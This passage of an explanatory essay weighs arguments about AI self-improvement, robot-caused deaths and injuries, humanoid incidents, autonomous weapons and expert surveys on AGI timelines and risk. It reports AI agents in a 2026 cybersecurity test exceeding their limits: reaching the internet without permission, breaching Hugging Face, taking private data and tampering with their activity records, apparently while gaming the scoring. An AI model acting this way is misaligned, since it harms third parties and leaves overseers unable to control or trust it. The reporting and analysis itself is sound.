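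Most of these obstacles would be worse in robotics. An AI system can test a change to a program, see whether it works and try again within minutes. Chan and colleagues warn that fields such as biology might depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world, and the same is true of a robot learning to lift a frail person out of bed. They also say that even if AI were better than people at everything, it might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) cautions that an explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to affect the world outside.

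### Has the acceleration started?

Nobody has yet measured a self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from automated research have not reached the threshold for an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close. Here they rely on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI. Two of the economists explain in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the paper works through a series of simple models. The economists wanted to know whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, should be expected to grow even faster.

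A rising share of automated work doesn't show that AI research will keep speeding itself up, because the automated tasks may be the easy ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to climb for the rest. If AI research works this way, agents could do a quarter of the tasks and produce only a single burst of progress. For the progress to sustain itself, each generation of agents would have to do harder tasks than the last.

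LeCun claims that language models lack a world model. If he is right, thousands of automated researchers might make language models cheaper and better without finding the idea that robots need. But Chan and colleagues say automated research could also produce entirely new approaches to AI, and nobody has shown that it won't.

Naam (2026) argues the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he reads AI models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar split of opinion in its report on a July 2025 expert workshop. Some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

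Ord raises a mathematical objection to the most dramatic forecasts. He calculates that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because those models neglect the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. If each new AI takes three months to train, only four generations can appear in a year. Each can be much better than the last, but progress can't approach infinity unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

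A few years of progress at ten times the usual speed would be enough to bring household humanoids much closer, and that does not require infinite growth. Ord identifies a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. But if each round of improvement required building new robots and the factories to make them, each round could take years.

The case for early robots therefore depends on three steps happening in turn. AI has to automate most of its own research, including the hard part. The resulting gains have to more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. The physical work then has to go quickly enough. Each step is plausible, but the evidence gets weaker from one to the next. Sceptics who expect these robots to be several decades away have to be confident that at least one step will fail.

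### Harm without a body

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. One reason, according to Chan and colleagues, is that as people do less AI research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to fix them. Another is that an AI system with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successors.

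Some AI agents have already acted outside the limits people set for them. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests, which each agent was supposed to complete on its own. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated with one another, reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

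TVN24's *Eksperci AI ostrzegają przed "eksplozją inteligencji". Apel do rządów* lists an Australian health-service website and several American government agencies among the other targets of an OpenAI model. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

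A program can do damage without a body. These agents had none, and they could still take private information from a company that had never agreed to be part of a test. The attack on Hugging Face also doesn't seem to have required malice or a wish to dominate anyone. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Their behavior resembles that of the Roomba that earns its reward by emptying its bin onto the carpet.

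Sceptics can reply that people caused these incidents. OpenAI chose to give its agents hacking exercises and was responsible for the isolation that failed. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been misconfigured. LeCun could call these engineering failures, like faulty brakes on a car, and expect engineers to fix them.

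The reply is right about who is responsible. It also gives a reason not to treat the attack as a machine takeover, since OpenAI could still stop its agents. But LeCun reassured people that a disaster would take many stupid mistakes at once, and two of the leading AI companies made serious mistakes with systems they knew were good at hacking. Stan reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models.

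## The case that robots harm people without being intelligent

In April 2007, a few weeks after South Korea announced its charter, British researchers held a public debate called "Rights for Robots" at the Science Museum's Dana Centre in London. The organisers' notice, *What will the next 50 years bring in robotics research?* (2007), listed Owen Holland, Tony Hirst, Murray Shanahan and Alan Winfield as speakers, with Noel Sharkey leading the discussion. The debate started from *Utopian Dream or Rise of the Machines?*, a paper the British government had commissioned, which predicted that robots might one day demand the same rights as citizens, including housing and "robo-healthcare".

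Holland, a professor at the University of Essex, called the paper sensationalist and "poorly supported by science", according to BBC News' *Robot future poses hard questions* (2007). Winfield, of the University of the West of England, called robot rights "just a distraction". He was more concerned about how far people would trust autonomous robots, and asked, "If an autonomous robot kills someone, whose fault is it?" In 2007 he thought the designer or operator was responsible, but he expected this to become less clear as robots became more autonomous.

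Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, worried about what would happen when military robots moved into civilian work. He asked people to imagine the British miners' strike with robots carrying water cannons, and said such machines were "coming, definitely". Sharkey, who had worked in geriatric nursing when he was young, could also imagine a future where it was cheaper to leave old people in a large hospital with machines looking after them.

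Sharkey and Winfield agreed with the sceptics that AGI was not close, but neither concluded that the ethics could wait. Sharkey called machine consciousness "a bit of a fairytale" in IOL's *Why do you ask?*, which reported that even enthusiasts put "proper artificial intelligence" at least 50 years away. Winfield told the same outlet that he worried much more about robot autonomy than robot intelligence, because "autonomous dumb robots" were likely very soon. Holland said that people needed to debate the ethical questions immediately.

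A robot can do harm even when it works as its designers intended. *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (Sharkey, 2008) describes child-minding robots that play games, recognise faces and alert a parent when a child wanders off. Because such a robot keeps a child physically safe, parents might leave the child alone with it for hours or even days. Sharkey acknowledged that nobody knew how this would affect children. His closest evidence was that infant monkeys with only lifeless objects to bond with developed severe social problems, but a child who spends some evenings with a robot is in a very different position.

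The evidence of physical injury is much better.

### Deaths in factories

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant, was the first person killed by a robot, in the 1979 accident that Sawyer recalled. In *Robots Are Already Killing People*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) recount that a one-ton robot was retrieving parts too slowly, so somebody asked Williams to climb into the storage rack and help. The robot hit him in the head and kept working, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family said the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn people that it was moving.

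Kenji Urada died in a robot accident at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in 1981. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes what appears to be the same accident. A repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. An industrial robot of that period followed a programmed path, whatever was in the way. Schneier and Ottenheimer quote a book on AI and criminal law that makes the accident sound like a decision to kill. According to the book, the robot determined that pushing Urada into another machine was the "most efficient way to eliminate the threat", but the 1986 paper describes no such reasoning.

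Sanderson and colleagues investigated a similar death in the United States in 1984. The robot repeated a 27-step cycle that took about a minute, removing hot castings from a machine, dipping them in a tank and passing them to a press. An operator with 15 years' experience entered its working area, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back of the robot swung round and trapped him against a steel "safety pole" meant to limit the arm's movement.

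The robot stalled when it hit him but kept pressing on his chest because it had not completed its programmed movement. His colleagues could not free him with the robot's handheld controller and had to fetch a second one. He died five days later. Software that reversed the arm after an unexpected collision might have saved him, without needing to recognise a person or understand what harm is. One American manufacturer already had such a system.

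The best count of later deaths in the United States is in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, who worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research body, searched official descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and checked each result by hand. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, and 83% involved a robot that stayed in one place.

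At least 24 of the 41 died during maintenance. Fences keep people away from an industrial robot while it works normally, but someone has to go inside when it jams or a sensor gets dirty. If the power is still on, clearing the fault can start the robot moving again. Two unnamed witnesses said, in a report that Fortune (2023) retold, that an engineer at Tesla's Texas factory was working on three robots in 2021 and did not realise that one was still on. It pinned him and drew blood before a colleague hit the emergency stop.

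Layne's total is uncertain. NIOSH had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne counted fewer deaths over more years. The two counts may have defined robots differently, since Layne says there is no clear definition. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that injury records have no standard codes for robots, so some cases are easy to miss.

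Both counts still come to fewer than three deaths a year. Layne found 19 deaths in the first half of the period he studied and 22 in the second, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The installations are global and the deaths are American, so these figures don't give a death rate, but they suggest that deaths per robot fell.

Non-fatal injuries are much more common. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims in that state alone, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Most of the Ohio injuries were minor, and 85% of the claims involved a week or less off work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the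 total cost.

"Robot-related" is a broad category. About a fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, which includes straining a muscle while lifting robot parts. In 19% of the claims, the robot had no power. Only 3% clearly involved an autonomous or automatic robot, although the descriptions were too vague to classify another 21%. These figures support the claim that people get hurt around unintelligent machines, but they provide very little evidence about the "autonomous dumb robots" that Winfield feared.

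### When a machine misreads what is in front of it

In November 2023 a robot at a South Korean vegetable packing plant grabbed a man who had come to inspect it and crushed him against a conveyor belt. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was lifting. The police gave a different account in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). One officer said the machine did not use advanced AI and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another said the man had approached with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the robot's sensors, and that this was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a person with a box.

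The police account makes more sense because the robot checked only for boxes. It had no way to recognise people, so it could not have confused a person with something else.

In March 2018, an Uber test car with much more capable software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at 45 miles per hour, so it was then about 110 metres away and had plenty of room to slow down.

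The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reports that it first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times, and quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The classification matters because software uses it to predict movement. A vehicle will probably stay in its lane, but a person on foot may walk across it. By the time the system determined that a crash was imminent, the braking it was permitted to use could not prevent one. Uber had also designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the human operator to take over, but the operator was looking down towards her phone.

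The car killed Herzberg without intent or general intelligence, though it had to be autonomous enough for Uber to let it drive on a public road. Schneier and Ottenheimer say that official reports also implicate Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires a driver to keep watch, in more than 40 deaths since 2016. They argue that such deaths are no different from the old factory accidents. That seems right about intention, but the people at risk are different. Herzberg did not work for Uber, had no safety training and had not entered a fenced area.

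Robots can also harm people while trying to follow spoken instructions. Engineers increasingly control robots with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) opens with an old person in a care home who asks a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". A human carer knows that this means pleasantly warm, that old people's skin burns easily, and that somebody with poor feeling in the feet may not notice the heat. A robot could run scalding water even though it had understood every word and was trying to do as it was told.

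People leave a safe temperature out of the instruction because they take it for granted. This resembles the badly specified goal that worries Bostrom, but the robot can do harm without being clever enough to resist anyone. Engineers could solve the problem for baths by fitting a valve that limits the water temperature. They can't build a safeguard for every request, such as one to clear away the rubbish when the resident's pills are in a paper bag.

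This danger is still mostly a forecast. None of the deaths described above came from a misunderstood request, and Rachman and colleagues say that most robots now in use are older, single-purpose industrial machines, which take no such requests. They also calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right will make 100 mistakes a day. Most of these would probably be harmless, such as failing to pick up a sock, but in a care home one might involve hot coffee or a person's arm.

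### Humanoids among the public

About 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Many of these robots can do little on their own. According to an AFP report carried in 24 Chasa's *Хуманоиден робот уплаши жена на улица в Макао*, most of the impressive demonstrations are still preprogrammed or remote-controlled. But a humanoid is heavy and stands upright, so it can hurt someone just by falling over.

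The energy of a fall is the robot's mass, multiplied by the strength of gravity and by the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass falls 0.9 metres, this gives

70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules.

A 10 kg sack of potatoes would have to fall more than six metres to release the 620 joules that the robot releases when it falls. If the robot toppled like a stiff, evenly weighted pole 1.8 metres tall, the top of its head would hit the floor at about 26 kilometres per hour. A person underneath would not absorb all of the energy, because some would go into the floor and the robot's joints, and good software might bend the knees to soften the fall. But a remote-controlled humanoid and a highly intelligent one release the same energy if they weigh the same and fall the same distance.

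A factory arm bolted to the floor does not have this problem, but a humanoid does. Brooks warned that the emergency button that makes an industrial robot safe may therefore make a humanoid more dangerous.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, collects reports of AI incidents and publishes summaries of them. AI writes the summaries, so their details may be wrong. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes one humanoid that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu, and another that fell over on a stage in Shenzhen. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a laboratory test in July 2025 in which a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree thrashed about while hanging from a crane and brought the crane down, narrowly missing the technicians.

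Several other incidents involved kicks. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that was copying a person's movements. A robot that only copies movements will copy a kick whether or not anyone is standing in front of it. In June 2026, a humanoid performing martial-arts moves near children in Xinjiang kicked a boy, who was not seriously hurt. According to the AI Incident Database, there were reportedly no clear barriers, and the cause remains unknown.

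The most serious of these injuries happened at a science museum in Hubei. A Unitree humanoid giving a martial-arts demonstration kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The museum's operator settled with her family.

News coverage can exaggerate this sort of danger. In March 2026 a woman in Macau went to hospital after she noticed a humanoid robot behind her on the pavement. It had not touched her, but a video of police officers leading it away spread widely. The man in charge of the robot said it had been running on programmed instructions and remote supervision and was simply waiting for her to move, according to The Indian Express' *'Tech needs manners'* (2026). A handful of incidents is enough to show that people are already putting powerful machines next to children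 without the fence that a factory would require. It can't show how dangerous humanoids are per hour of use, because nobody has published the number of hours.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to select its exact target and attack. For decades, defensive guns on warships, such as the American Phalanx, have been able to detect an incoming missile and fire without an order, because a human crew might react too slowly.

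It is much harder to establish whether a weapon has ever selected a person and killed them without human approval. The South Korean sentry robot had cameras and pattern-recognition software to tell people from trees, and IOL reported that its machine gun could be programmed to shoot people up to 500 metres away. These capabilities don't show that it ever shot anyone.

In 2007 a robotic anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers. Schneier and Ottenheimer say it swung round and fired dozens of rounds after a "possible software failure". If so, the gun fired when nobody wanted it to but didn't select the soldiers as targets, so the incident is more like the factory accidents than an attack by an autonomous weapon.

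Sharkey reported in 2008 that Western forces had deployed more than 5,000 mobile robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly for surveillance and bomb disposal. Some carried guns, but he knew of no reports that they had killed anyone. Armed drones had killed many innocent people, including children, although a human still decided when each drone fired. He expected this to change because armies wanted one soldier to launch attacks by many robots, and one person can't control several at once.

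The best-known disputed case since then comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020. It described these weapons as able to attack without a data connection to an operator. But the panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while selecting its own target, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to approve an attack. Investigators may never settle cases like this, because the wreckage of a drone that can attack with or without an operator is unlikely to show whether a person or the drone chose the target.

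Sharkey's main objection was that no computer could reliably tell a civilian from a combatant. The sensors were too poor, and programmers lacked a usable definition, since the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as somebody who isn't a combatant. Cameras and image recognition have improved a lot since 2008, so his point about sensors is weaker now, but the problem of definition remains. Software may recognise a rifle, but a farmer can carry one, and a soldier holding one may be trying to surrender.

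An army can deploy a weapon even if it identifies civilians badly, so such weapons aren't necessarily far off. Their poor identification makes them more dangerous. Governments are still negotiating over limits.

### Who is at fault

Sceptics can accept this record and still reply that it has nothing to do with intelligent robots. Investigators often blamed people. Sanderson and colleagues thought the operator's behaviour may have been the main cause of the 1984 death, since a course he had attended a few weeks earlier warned against entering the robot's working area. Police in South Korea said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a machine fault, according to SunStar. The NTSB gave the Uber operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of Herzberg's death. On this view, these deaths are like those caused by forklifts and lathes, and give no reason to expect machines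 to turn against people.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a factory accident as an early robot uprising. Schneier and Ottenheimer sometimes come close to doing so when they worry that robots are already "deciding" to kill people, since the accidents they describe don't show any such decision. We also can't learn from the record whether a much more intelligent robot would obey its owners.

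But anyone who makes this reply accepts Winfield's main point. If human decisions caused these deaths, rules for the people who build and use robots could have prevented some of them, regardless of when AGI arrives. After the 1984 death, the company replaced its safety rails with a fence that covered the gaps. In Ohio, robot-related claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues think safety standards may have helped. Better technology may also have contributed, and their study can't separate the two effects.

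What gets called an "error" can also result from a design decision. Uber expected an operator to stay alert in a car that usually drove itself, ready for the rare moment when it failed. People tend to stop paying attention in that situation, and the NTSB criticised Uber for not adequately addressing this. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Winfield had said in 2007 that responsibility would become harder to assign as robots became more autonomous, and in 2019 investigators divided it among the operator, Uber, a state agency and the victim.

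Factories reduce the danger mainly by separating robots from people and cutting the power before anyone goes near them. Neither method works for a robot that has to help an old man out of the bath. Its makers could keep it light and weak, but then it might not be able to hold him. A stronger robot would need to recognise when he is slipping or in pain, which requires more intelligence than the machines that have killed people so far had.

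## What surveys of researchers show, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Brooks, Etzioni and LeCun are well known, but three people's opinions are a poor guide to what most computer scientists think. Surveys are a better guide. The main ones cover when machines will match or beat people at intellectual or paid work, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. They don't cover robots that could harm people, which already exist. The survey results are fairly direct evidence on whether AGI is far off, but only loose evidence on whether people will keep control of it.

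Many of the researchers who answered expect a long wait. In the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would be able to beat people at every task by 2042. In the 2016 survey, the date was 2061. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years passed between the two surveys.

### Who answered, and what they said

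*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports the results of a questionnaire sent in 2012 and 2013 to people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on AGI, members of a Greek AI society, and 100 of the field's most-cited authors. The median respondent gave an even chance that a machine would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2040. Among the most-cited authors, the median was 2050. Over 40% of the respondents were people who had attended AGI conferences, who presumably find AGI more achievable than most of their colleagues do.

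Etzioni doubted that these groups represented the field, so in 2016 he polled the fellows of AAAI and published the results in MIT Technology Review. He asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None of the 80 who replied expected it within 10 years, and two-thirds chose "more than 25 years".

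Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. The most popular answer, "more than 25 years," also covered any time after 2041 when the survey was done in 2016, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2500.

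In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. For that survey, it e-mailed about 20,000 people and offered them $50 each, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people who worry about extinction would have no special reason to reply.

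AI Impacts collected responses to its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The responses came 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before most of the automated research that Chan and colleagues describe.

In March 2025 an AAAI panel, separate from the one that met at Asilomar in 2009, published a report on the future of AI research. The report included a poll of 475 people, most of them academics, that asked about methods, not dates.

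The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the surveys work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's estimates from April and May 2026.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026. They had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Preprints counted, and anyone can post one without review by other scientists, so qualifying for the poll was easier than publishing at a leading conference.

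| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 conference-goers, society members and most-cited authors | 31% | Year with a 50% chance of a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person | Median 2040 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | 41% | When we will achieve superintelligence | Within 10 years: 0%; 10–25 years: 7.5%; more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
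| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 21% | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do (a) every task, (b) every occupation better and more cheaply than people | (a) 2061; (b) 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from the same conferences | 17% | Same questions | (a) 2060; (b) 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 15% | Same questions | (a) 2047; (b) 2116 |
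| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six | 10% | Same questions | (a) 2042; (b) 2098 |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics | Unclear | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | Unlikely or very unlikely: 76% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Its standing panel of experts | Invited panel | When AI will beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance that most panelists will agree it exists before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
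| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Unclear | When AI will match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | Exists already: 22.3%; within 2 years: 24.3%; 3–5 years: 19.4%; never: 3.9% |

Nearly half of the Cybernews respondents thought that AGI already existed or would exist within two years, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected it in 2050. Different definitions of AGI probably explain part of the gap. A program could match a well-trained person across a wide range of tasks and still be worse than the best lawyers or accountants at running a case or an audit from start to finish. Neither definition requires a body, so these are not forecasts of when household humanoids will arrive.

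The Cybernews poll is also small. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 researchers at random, chance could have moved a result of 50% by ten points in either direction.

These polls agree more closely on whether current methods are enough. In the AAAI poll, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% said that current methods are enough. The 52.4% amounts to two-thirds of the respondents who don't think AGI already exists, assuming that nobody who thinks it exists also said it needs a breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% said superintelligence needs one. Many respondents therefore agree with LeCun that something is missing. But some of Cybernews's respondents must expect the missing part soon, because 66% of them said that AGI existed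 or would arrive within five years.

### Why one survey produced both 2047 and 2116

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions. One produced a forecast of 2047 and the other 2116, so people who expect AGI soon and sceptics can both quote the survey accurately.

One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labour, the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The two dates were 69 years apart, even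 though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

The dates Grace and colleagues reported are less reliable than they look because of how they were calculated. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. If respondents disagree strongly, small changes in their answers can move that year a long way. In an extreme case, where half are certain of 2030 and half of 2090, the average stays at 50% for 60 years, and the method gives no reason to choose one year in that period over another.

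This doesn't explain the gap, because both dates came from the same method. Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what does, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold science back.
- Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties.
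- Some may have answered about adoption in spite of the instruction.
- Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

The respondents' own examples count against the last explanation. If it were right, 2047 would mostly be a date for software and 2116 a date for machines with bodies, and the survey would support the view that intelligent robots are about a century away. But when respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computing and mathematics (91 answers) and science (77), followed by healthcare, management and the arts. If they had mainly been worried about what robots can do with their hands, more of them would surely have named manual jobs such as plumbing.

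The forecast also depends on the format of the question, even among researchers from the same community surveyed in the same month. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would be until high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040. The others estimated the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057. The published date gives the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

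AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range describes what the respondents thought much better than a single year would. In the December 2024 survey, the answers to the two questions were still 56 years apart.

### Who did not answer

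Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited never replied. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and those in industry were 61% as likely. In the peer-reviewed version of the survey paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues still conclude that most groups responded at similar rates.

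The survey dates are probably somewhat too late because the surveys include too few people from industry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, these companies also publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, and people in Asia were also slightly less likely than average to reply.

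Other biases could push the dates in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. A more important problem, according to the paper, is that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check whether their dates deserve trust.

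### What odds researchers give to catastrophe

AI Impacts also asked respondents for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean 16%. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

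These answers make it unlikely that computer scientists in general regard the danger as science fiction. But they are very weak evidence of what respondents think about robots, because a respondent could have been thinking of an engineered virus or a gradual loss of political power. The main question also set no time limit.

Critics think the survey makes researchers look more alarmed than they are, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests. They most often suspect that worried people were more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. She also found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave the same median, 5%.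 Grace has an interest in defending her work, but this is a good check, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey out of alarm about it.

The greater weakness is that people are bad at putting numbers on such events. One version of the 2023 question asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for catastrophes caused by AI in any way. This can't be right, because the broader category includes the narrower one. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the narrower question probably drew higher numbers because it described how the disaster would happen. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

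So the exact percentages deserve little trust. The pattern behind them is more reliable, because it also appears in answers to questions that don't ask for the probability of extinction. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 53% of respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. For the survey, this meant technology advancing more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2009 AAAI panel was more sceptical.

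Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. Over 80% of respondents thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, like the Roomba that empties its bin onto the carpet. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. LeCun would presumably agree with that assessment, but a system can cause trouble without seeking power, as the Roomba does.

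In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among those with at least 20 years in their field. Some researchers evidently believe both that the public's fears are misinformed and that there is reason to be afraid.

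Most researchers do not worry about extinction from day to day. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Portfolio reports that just 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Only 4% of those invited to the survey responded. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, 83% thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9% considered malicious use by people the main danger of the next ten years, according to Alliancy.

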